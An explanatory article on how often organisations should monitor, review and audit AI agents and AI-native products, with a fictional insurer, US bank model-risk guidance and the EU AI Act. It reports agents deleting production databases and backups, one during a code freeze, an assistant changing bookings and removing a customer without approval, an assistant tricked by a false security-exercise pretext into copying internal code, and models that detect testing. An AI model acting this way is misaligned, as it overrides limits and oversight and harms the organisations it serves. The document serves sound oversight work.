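# Oversight cadences for organisations using AI agents and AI-native products

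## What an oversight cadence is and what a yearly calendar covers

An oversight cadence is the set of intervals and triggers by which an organisation monitors, reviews, audits and reports on an AI system. Intervals set the dates of regular checks, such as a quarterly review or a yearly audit, while triggers are events that prompt a check regardless of the schedule, such as a new version of the underlying model. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, is responsible for the cadence whether it built the system or bought it.

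Many deployers schedule oversight on a yearly calendar, a habit that comes partly from bank supervision. This calendar is least suited to AI agents, which take actions on their own, and to AI-native products, whose suppliers may change the underlying model every few weeks.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that no consensus definition exists. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents by their common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that a user sets. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent with the right access can update a customer record or send a payment itself. Joint guidance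 from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts makes the same distinction.

An AI agent has four main components. The model interprets input and determines the next step. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. The memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside sources. The tools are software functions that let the agent act on other systems, for example by searching a database or making a payment. When a customer asks for a refund, for example, the model processes the message together with its instructions, calls a tool to fetch the order, checks the order against the refund rules, calls a second tool to issue the refund, and stores a note in memory for the next time the customer writes. Changing just one component can alter the outcome, so a review that examines only the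 model can miss the cause of a fault.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, distinguishes agents from automation by whether someone can define success without specifying every step. If the steps are fixed in advance, the process is automation. According to IMDA, most agents in businesses are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some freedom to decide.

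### Action-space, autonomy and human involvement

What an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it may take, which depends on its tools and the permissions attached to them. The World Economic Forum calls roughly the same thing "authority". Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

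The two can come apart. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody supervising it. It can do very little, and it does that little with high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user is the opposite case. IMDA illustrates all four combinations with an agent that helps software engineers:

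| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the contents of folders; needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features and fixes independently |

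For someone setting a cadence, an agent's action-space indicates how much harm one wrong action could do, and its autonomy indicates how many actions could go by before a person sees one. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) treats both as design choices. It contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which has some autonomy but little authority, with a personal digital assistant that reaches sensitive data across several systems and needs much more scrutiny. A deployer that cannot review an agent often enough can therefore remove some of its permissions instead.

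IMDA sorts human involvement into four levels:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for instance before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
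- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

The Knight Institute essay that IMDA cites for these levels describes five. The extra level makes the user a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches and asks the user for preferences and direction, but the user may have no way to take direct control. The boundaries between levels are somewhat arbitrary, but as people approve fewer actions in advance, more depends on what they check later. At the last level, people check only after the agent has acted, on the schedule set by the cadence.

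### AI-native products

An AI-native product, such as ChatGPT, is one whose main function depends on an AI model. Product Talk's *AI Native*, a glossary entry for people who design software, contrasts such products with existing ones to which a company has added AI features. An email program with a button that summarises long messages belongs to the second group, because mail still arrives if the model fails.

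*A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered 106 practitioner sources from December 2022 to May 2025 and found the definition of "AI-native" unclear and still evolving. The most common element, which appeared in 23 sources, was that AI is the founding principle of the design and not a later addition. More than 60% of the material came from open-source project documentation, so the review is better evidence of how developers use the term than of how buyers or regulators understand it.

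The telecoms definition that *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) quotes is looser, since it includes systems in which AI augments older rule-based mechanisms "when needed". In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, the computer scientist Cheng Tan sets a much stricter test, based on who may change the system. An AI must be able to rewrite the system's code and recognise when a rewrite is due, while people keep control of the system's purpose and every change passes a check before release. A storage program written in conventional code therefore qualifies if an agent continually rewrites it within those limits, while a database with an added machine-learning component does not.

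Dependence on a model is the more useful criterion for oversight, because changing the model in a product that depends on it changes the product. A deployer can also easily apply this criterion to a supplier's claims by asking whether the product's main function would still work with the model switched off. Tan's criterion matters for a narrower group of systems, those that can revise themselves between reviews.

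One system can be both an agent and an AI-native product, because "agent" describes how a system behaves and "AI-native" describes what a product depends on. The overlap is common, and 25 of the sources that Cao and colleagues reviewed mention autonomous or agentic behaviour as a characteristic of AI-native applications. But an image generator that only returns a picture is AI-native without being an agent, and a company can add an agent to an accounting package that already worked well without one.

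### Four layers of oversight, two ways of timing them

Oversight of such systems has four layers, which different people carry out for different purposes.

Continuous monitoring is automated measurement and alerting while the system runs. In IMDA's framework, typical alerts go off when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too many times within a set period. Periodic review is a scheduled examination by people who can change, restrict or stop the system. An audit is an examination by people independent of those who build and run the system. Board reporting gives directors the information they need to decide how much risk the organisation will accept and where it will allow AI.

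Monitoring of an agent that pays refunds might show that payments doubled overnight. Reviewers would work out why, and whether the agent's spending limit still makes sense. Auditors would check that the reviewers did this properly and that the records support their conclusions. Monitoring, review and audit cannot replace one another. Monitoring detects only what somebody thought to measure, so an agent that pays the wrong customers promptly and in ordinary amounts may not trigger an alert.

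Organisations use these words loosely. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle routine IT requests such as password resets, and has a designated reviewer "audit" a cross-section of its actions biweekly. Unless that reviewer is independent of the team that runs the agent, this is periodic review under another name. ("Biweekly" is itself ambiguous, as it can mean twice a week or every two weeks. A written cadence should say which.)

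Any human check can start on a set date or in response to an event. Computer security specialists have used this distinction for years. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advised federal agencies on how to keep renewing an IT system's permission to run. Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring* describes the two options. In the time-driven form, the responsible official receives a notice on a predetermined date, and the organisation chooses the frequency to match the risk. In the event-driven form, the trigger might be new information about a threat, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, or a new business requirement. The advice is now part of NIST's main guide to managing security risk.

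A sound cadence needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. An event can prompt a review of a sudden change between scheduled dates, but only if somebody notices the event and recognises it as a reason to look. Scheduled reviews are also needed to catch slow changes that nobody noticed. The guidance from the Australian centre and its partners includes a scenario in which an organisation uses neither. The organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits its excessive privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

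### The ordinary yearly calendar

No standard template exists, but a yearly calendar for AI usually has six parts. Early in the year, the legal and risk teams update the AI policy, which sets out the permitted uses and who may approve them. Managers then review the risk register, which lists each known risk with its owner, rating and countermeasures. The teams that run each system update its impact assessment, a written analysis of whom the system could harm and how. Internal audit picks a few systems or controls and checks a sample of records against the policy. Staff complete their training. Finally, someone summarises this work in a report for the board.

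The tasks follow this order because auditors need a current policy to test against and directors need the audit results. Most of the tasks deal with documents, responsibilities and staff knowledge. The audit sample may be the only time in the year that someone outside the operating team looks at what a system did.

The yearly calendar has strengths that a deployer should be slow to give up. It makes people review systems that have caused no trouble, which busy managers would otherwise leave alone. It gives auditors time to gather records and interview staff, which nobody could do properly every week. If the audit report arrives before the directors set the budget, its recommendations are more likely to get funding. Repeating the same exercise each year also lets people compare one year with the last.

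Yearly reviews also suit problems that develop slowly. One is what IMDA calls loss of tradecraft, where staff forget how to do the entry-level tasks that agents have taken over and may be unable to step in when an agent fails. Another is agent sprawl, the spread of agents across an organisation without central management. According to the World Economic Forum, this can begin when employees build agents for their own workflows and useful ones pass from team to team. A yearly search for the risk register will find some undeclared agents, though possibly many months after they started work.

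### The example: a fictional insurer

A fictional insurer serves as the running example from here on. All its figures are invented. It uses four AI systems:

| System | What it does | Human involvement | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling agent | Books and moves internal meetings | Agent operates, human observes | Changes rarely |
| Refund agent | Makes 2,000 refunds a day to customers | Agent operates, human approves: staff approve only refunds above a set amount | Changes when the insurer edits the instructions or the supplier replaces the model |
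| Claims assistant | Reads claim files, requests missing documents and drafts a recommendation | Agent proposes, human operates: a claims handler approves every action | The supplier updates it weekly |
| Infrastructure agent | Maintains the insurer's servers and can change its production databases, the live records of policies and claims | Agent operates, human approves: an engineer approves only deletions | Changes when engineers add tools or permissions, or the supplier replaces the model |

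The supplier accurately markets the claims assistant as an AI-native product, since it could neither read a file nor draft anything without a model. It is also an agent, but with limited autonomy. The scheduling agent has the most autonomy of the four systems and can do the least damage. If it books the wrong room, somebody can move the meeting. The infrastructure agent may go for days without doing anything notable, but a single bad change could corrupt the records that the other systems rely on.

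The insurer currently oversees all four on the same yearly calendar. Each has one entry in the risk register and one impact assessment, and the board reads about them together in December.

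## Why a yearly review can come too late

A yearly review is a good guide to the next twelve months only if the system stays roughly the same, and most of the insurer's systems won't. The supplier updates the claims assistant weekly, so a team that examines it every December sees one version in 52. The refund agent and the infrastructure agent change less often, but either could do a lot of damage between reviews even without changing.

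### Models, tools and permissions change

The model is the part of an AI product that changes most visibly. In late April 2026, a software founder called Claude Opus 4.6 "Anthropic's flagship" in a post reproduced in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. According to its announcements, Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A supplier that always used Anthropic's strongest generally available model would have switched models at least twice in under seven months. A deployer can sometimes stay on an older version for a while, so not every release reaches every customer at once.

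Tools can change with less notice. Many agents reach outside systems through plug-ins that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Google Cloud warns that an attacker can use a silent update to add malicious components to a previously harmless plug-in. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, says that researchers at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal also found counterfeit add-ons for the agent OpenClaw. These posed as ordinary automation packages but carried backdoors and data-stealing software.

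Permissions tend to widen too, often for good reasons, as when an engineer gives the infrastructure agent one more tool to finish a job. Even an unchanged permission can be a poor guide to risk. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff gave a company's internal assistant a false story about an authorised security exercise and access to an outside account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account. A yearly check that the list of approved sites was still accurate would have found nothing wrong.

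Practitioners at three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 described the pace of change as a barrier to monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two of the workshops were by invitation, one for 33 specialists from federal agencies and one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society. Both covered six broad questions, such as what people monitor today and what stands in their way. At the third, 157 attendees listed monitoring targets and barriers in breakout groups. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes and shared documents, sorting the statements by theme. The team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

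Attendees described difficulty "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and making sure, before they used a new feature, that they could monitor it and that it complied with policy. They asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date as the systems change. Growth was another barrier, because people who check outputs by hand struggle to keep up as new users and sites join. One reviewed paper, by Manheim and colleagues, predicts that standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

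This is evidence that specialists see a problem, but it does not measure how often the problem causes harm. The attendees did not agree on a remedy. Rao and colleagues list the right cadence for monitoring as an open question, along with one attendee's question, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

### Agents work fast and pass errors on

A clerk who misunderstands a refund rule may make a few dozen mistakes before a colleague notices, but an agent with the same misunderstanding applies it to every matching case, day and night. The refund agent issues a refund every 43 seconds on average, which is slow for software. An agent that gets stuck retrying can take several actions a second.

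An agent's error can also spread through connected systems. In an alert of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, listed such cascading failures among the risks of agents. It added that when several agents interact, it is harder to see what happened and who is accountable.

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant misreads the date on which a customer cancelled a policy, and a hurried claims handler approves the entry. The refund agent later reads the record and repays premium that the customer owed. Anyone who examined the refund agent alone would find that the payment matched the record. The insurer's risk register lists each system separately, so this fault falls under neither entry. Kroll's *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System* describes compounding errors that often stay invisible until they surface as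 a financial loss, a complaint or a regulator's inquiry. Kroll is a risk consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible. The longer a wrong record stands, the more systems copy it or act on it, and the more work it takes to correct.

### Tests before release miss rare faults

Thorough testing at the start helps, but an agent can pass a test and still fail the same task the next day. Rao and colleagues point out that the output of AI systems usually varies even when the input does not. Most pre-release tests also take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do. Models have sometimes detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

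The problem is worse when errors are rare. Suppose the refund agent gets one refund in 10,000 wrong. If testers run 1,000 independent trials before launch, the probability of seeing no errors is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. They would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The agent makes that many refunds in its first 15 days. Live operation therefore tests the agent on far more refunds than the trials before launch, but the insurer learns from it only if somebody examines the results.

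### How wrong refunds build up

At an error rate of one in 10,000, the refund agent makes one wrong refund every five days on average. The number that builds up between reviews is:

wrong refunds = refunds per day × error rate × days between reviews

For a yearly review, that gives 2,000 × 0.0001 × 365 = 73 errors. The table also shows the result if a change, such as a new model version, raised the error rate to one in 100.

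| Time between reviews | Wrong refunds at 1 in 10,000 | Wrong refunds at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 73 | 7,300 |
| A month | 6 | 608 |
| A week | 1.4 | 140 |

Seventy-three mistakes among 730,000 refunds may be tolerable, and the clerks who used to do the work may well have made more. If each mistake costs a few pounds, the insurer could reasonably keep its yearly review. The right-hand column is more worrying because nobody knows in advance which change will make the agent a hundred times worse.

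The calculation also overstates the benefit of reviews, because it assumes that reviewers find the fault when they look. If they check 500 refunds at random and one in 10,000 is wrong, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing an error. A shorter interval limits the damage only if reviewers have a better way to find errors, such as starting from customers' complaints or automatically comparing every payment with its order.

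### Approval without a second look

Some organisations do not hold even a yearly review. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether government offices can oversee agents. It draws on a literature review and six interviews with officials at six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). All the interviewees came from a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

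The officials described oversight as a series of approvals. A project team approaches the data protection, cybersecurity or accessibility unit when it starts a new project, wants to process a new kind of data, moves a prototype to the next stage or adds a feature. These units have real power, including vetoes. But once they have given approval, or once the system is in use, the agencies do not generally treat oversight as ongoing. Only one interviewee could name a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

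Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will strain this arrangement further. Communication between project teams and a separate unit is already too burdensome, and an agent produces too many events for a team to consult the unit about each one. They would therefore give much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents. Some central supervision would have to remain, partly because the technology may influence the judgement of staff who work alongside it.

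Six volunteers from one country cannot show how common the pattern is. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of concerns about information security and privacy. The interviews also dealt mainly with how agencies approve digital projects in general, so they include no example of an AI agent that went wrong after approval. Still, a yearly review would be progress for an office that works this way, because it would at least set a date for somebody to look at the system again.

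### Slow faults and fast faults

If a fault does its damage over weeks or months, frequent enough reviews can stop it partway. Some faults do all their damage within seconds, minutes or a few hours. To stop one of these in time, a deployer needs automatic limits or a human checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's approval.

According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Amazon used Anthropic's Claude to match author records with product listings in its store. The job ran 860% over budget, cost $1.8 million and failed, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. Ordinary faulty code tends to crash, but a badly configured model job can keep running and add to a monthly bill. This is why mistakes that used to be "trivially cheap" have become "catastrophically expensive", as Tom's Hardware quotes from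 the reports. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples do not reflect how its teams work.

Monthly reviews would very probably have caught this overrun. An overrun of 860% implies a budget of about $188,000. If spending was even over the five months, the job used up its budget in about 16 days, and anyone who compared spending with the budget at the end of the first month would have seen the problem. By then, Amazon would have spent about $360,000, a fifth of the final bill. A yearly review on a date unrelated to the job would have had only a five in twelve chance of falling within those five months.

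Even frequent meetings may not catch a problem in time. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. The company's retail technology staff already met weekly, and they devoted their next meeting to the incidents. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a document for that meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody then deleted the reference, so the cause remains in dispute. If the original version was right, the pattern had continued through more than five months of weekly meetings.

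*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells in detail a case of a fast fault from Mandiant's report. A global financial services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger, and the agent could directly read and change the billing databases. When it came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt used paid services. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

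Even a daily review would have come too late, since the agent made over four calls a second. Churchill proposes a spending ceiling that the system checks before each call. At the average price of these calls, a $500 ceiling would have stopped the agent after about 150 of them, in well under a minute. Reviewers could still have helped by asking, before launch, why the agent had no ceiling and why it could change the billing databases directly. They would have needed to ask only once, so how often they usually reviewed the agent would have made little difference.

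PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its data even faster. According to its founder, Jer Crane, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Computing reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. In remarks reproduced in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane put the blame on the way a whole industry connects agents to production systems, not on one bad agent.

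The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to convene a review. But reviewers who had checked the agent's access earlier might have found that one call could erase both the data and the backups, and a recent incident had given them reason to check. Fortune (2025) reported in July that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the production system. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, said that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Between that report and the PocketOS deletion, a firm with quarterly reviews would have had about three chances to ask whether its own agents could do the same, while a firm that held its yearly review each June would have had none.

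Even minor faults can do harm quickly. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the change. A later review could at best have led to an apology. The agency recommends that a person review and approve such actions.

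The insurer's steady trickle of wrong refunds is a slow fault, while a corrupted production database would be a fast one. Reviewing the infrastructure agent more often would help mainly by revealing dangerous permissions sooner. The agent already has one such permission: an engineer has to approve only its deletions, so it could overwrite every policy record without approval.

### Objections to more frequent reviews

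Constant human oversight is impractical at scale. Spending two minutes on each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily payments would take staff about 67 hours a day. Attendees at the NIST workshops mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, the added expense of keeping a person involved, and the difficulty of hiring qualified experts. Rao and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. These are good reasons not to have people watch everything, but they apply much less to a monthly review, for which one person could read 200 selected refunds in a working day. However, a deployer that adds reviews without adding reviewers will soon overload the ones it has.

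To catch its overspending, Amazon needed an automatic alert, not another meeting. An alert on the day the budget ran out would have come two weeks before a monthly review, and The Next Web reports that Amazon's engineers are now building automated caps on project spending. Alerts are less able to replace a review when wrong refunds are of ordinary size, because somebody has to compare payments with what customers were owed, or at least design the check that does so.

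Evidence supports the complaint that committees create queues. Officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues often described relations between project and compliance teams as adversarial, with long rounds of revision before approval. Some admitted to "self-censorship", or to scaling down their projects before the compliance units saw them. One attendee at the NIST workshops said an organisation could take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. Such delays can damage oversight as well as slow the work, because people who dread dealing with a committee share less information with it.

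But most of these delays arose when a team had to wait for permission. Reviewing a running system need not hold anything up. The refund agent can keep paying refunds while reviewers read last month's records, and they can stop it if they find a reason to. The German officials also reported smoother cooperation where experts from several units, including those responsible for oversight, sat together on a project's steering team. If the insurer sent every update of the claims assistant to a monthly committee, it would create its own queue, with about four updates waiting at each meeting. It would do better to let a small team check routine updates as they arrive and keep the committee for the serious ones.

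A yearly review may be enough for some agents. An agent that can only read public documents and summarise them for staff cannot make payments or delete or send anything, and the person who asked for the summary has a chance to spot mistakes. But read-only access can still cause harm if, for example, an agent reads customers' medical claims and reveals them in an answer to the wrong person. A yearly review is also safe only while the agent's permissions stay the same, so someone must report when it gains permission to write or send.

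The insurer's scheduling agent can make changes, but staff can easily reverse its mistakes. A yearly review is enough, as long as the insurer moves the review forward whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission.

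## Review intervals in laws, supervisory guidance and standards

Before a deployer chooses its own review intervals, it needs to find out which ones it already has to keep. These can come from legislation, a financial supervisor, a contract, a certificate or the organisation's own policies. The deployer has to check each system separately, because a company may have strict duties for one product and none for another.

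For each system, the deployer should establish where it operates and in which industry, since a bank, an insurer and a government department answer to different authorities. It should also establish whether it is legally the system's supplier, its user or both, and which decisions the system influences, because many rules cover only uses such as lending or recruitment. Then it should read its contracts and internal policies. A supplier's instructions may require checks at a set frequency, and a customer may require a certificate that involves a yearly audit. Auditors also test against internal policies. A policy that adopted a regulator's yearly review interval stays in force after the regulator withdraws that interval, and some American banks may have had such policies since April 2026.

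### The yearly review in American banking

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

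The OCC (2011) version of the guidance advised banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the bank was validating it sufficiently. Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected, preferably by people who neither built it nor use it. The yearly review could be brief, since it might simply affirm earlier validation work. Full validation was a separate, larger exercise, and the agencies called it good practice to repeat it "at some fixed interval" but did not specify one. They also advised banks to validate any material change to a model, regardless of the schedule.

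In practice, the distinction between review and validation weakened. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, reports that the 2011 guidance drove heavy spending on periodic validation cycles. Banks and recent OCC commentary indicated that people were applying it more prescriptively than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (October 2025), a bulletin for community banks, confirmed that they could choose how often to validate models based on their risks. It added that the guidance had never required annual validation.

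On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, does not set an annual review. A summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, lists the annual review among the deletions.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
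|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least yearly | No set interval |
| Full validation | Good practice at some fixed interval | Frequency varies with the model's purpose and method, how often and how far it changes, limits of the data, and practical constraints |
| Monitoring | Frequency to suit the model, new data or methods, and the size of the risk | Frequency of reports to suit the model, new data or methods, and materiality |
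| Review of the bank's policy | Yearly | No set interval |
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Total assets of $1 billion or more | Total assets over $30 billion |

In the new guidance, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgement, though models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than other models. If exposure and purpose both suggest low materiality, the bank may do little more than record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

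The guidance suits models that change at different speeds better than the old yearly minimum did. A stable, minor model no longer needs a review every twelve months, while frequent changes count as a reason to validate more often. But the guidance gives no method for converting its factors into an interval, so two banks with the same model could reasonably choose six months and two years. The yearly minimum was crude, but under it a bank that was short of staff could not argue for a longer interval.

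A bank would not break a rule by choosing too long an interval. The agencies state that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, they leave open action against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank may therefore still have to defend a long interval if a model then causes serious losses.

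### What footnote 3 leaves to banks

Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the language models on which most agents run. The guidance still covers other AI models. If a bank's agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model as a tool, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent that acts on the score.

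Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for these systems and anything else the guidance does not cover. A bank that runs a refund agent, for example, still has to decide who is responsible for it, how often somebody reviews it and what would prompt an earlier review. The agencies provide their list of factors for simpler models, but nothing prevents the bank from using it for the agent.

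The exclusion is defensible because detailed rules for agents written in April 2026 might not have lasted a year, whereas the 2011 guidance lasted fifteen. But it left banks with the least help on the systems that change fastest. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves.

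The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers comments and does not itself create duties. It still had no published timeline in August, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells software for this work. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026, though a bank should check their websites before relying on that.

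In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations. According to CIMCON, examiners ask whether a system can reach data outside its authorised scope, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. CIMCON also cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, of whom 72% named shutdown procedures or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. Even a well-prepared bank has a least-prepared area, so CIMCON goes too far in concluding that nearly three in four banks are not confident that they could stop a faulty model or report its failure.

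State supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing unnamed sources, that three leading federal regulators were asking banks, among other things, whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

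The fullest official treatment so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners dated 4 November. The US government now uses the title's term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, at any level of ability, so the framework covers ordinary customer-service agents. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than its model risk guidance, and plans to update it regularly. The framework groups sixteen subjects, from permitted use to internal audit, under six headings.

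The framework contains the factors that SR 26-2 withheld. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may adapt the frequency of its model risk work to four things:

- the potential consequences of the use
- how quickly the system changes
- how far its output varies when the input stays the same
- how much it relies on outside models or models that their suppliers continuously update

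A bank may also reassess each use before deployment and whenever a material change occurs. The framework usually uses the word "may" for such steps. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations for banks, although it shows what an OCC examiner is likely to consider.

A national bank that reviews its agents once a year therefore breaks no rule about intervals. But if the supplier replaces the underlying model every month, an examiner applying this framework could reasonably ask why the bank doesn't review more often, and past practice would be a poor answer.

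### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, with fines for breaches. Its main duties on continuing oversight apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and fewer to the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both.

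Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating", but the Act does not define "regular". The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, estimate their seriousness, take measures against them, and repeat these steps as information arrives from real use.

Article 72 requires the provider to have a documented plan for gathering that information through post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. That could matter for faults that spread between agents, such as the insurer's misread cancellation date.

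Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them.

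Article 26 sets no fixed review interval, but it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which can set one. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe any necessary maintenance measures, "including their frequency". If the instructions specify a monthly check, a deployer that checks quarterly is not using the system as instructed. A deployer should therefore look for required intervals in the instructions before signing the contract, and ask the provider for them if it finds none.

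The only yearly duty in Article 26 itself applies to deployers that use AI to identify people from recorded biometric data, such as faces in stored video. They must report on that use to the authorities.

Article 73 contains the Act's most precise timing rules, which apply after a serious incident. The term covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within a time limit that runs from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

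| Incident | Latest report | If the provider learns of it on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 March |
| Death | 10 days | 13 March |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 18 March |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

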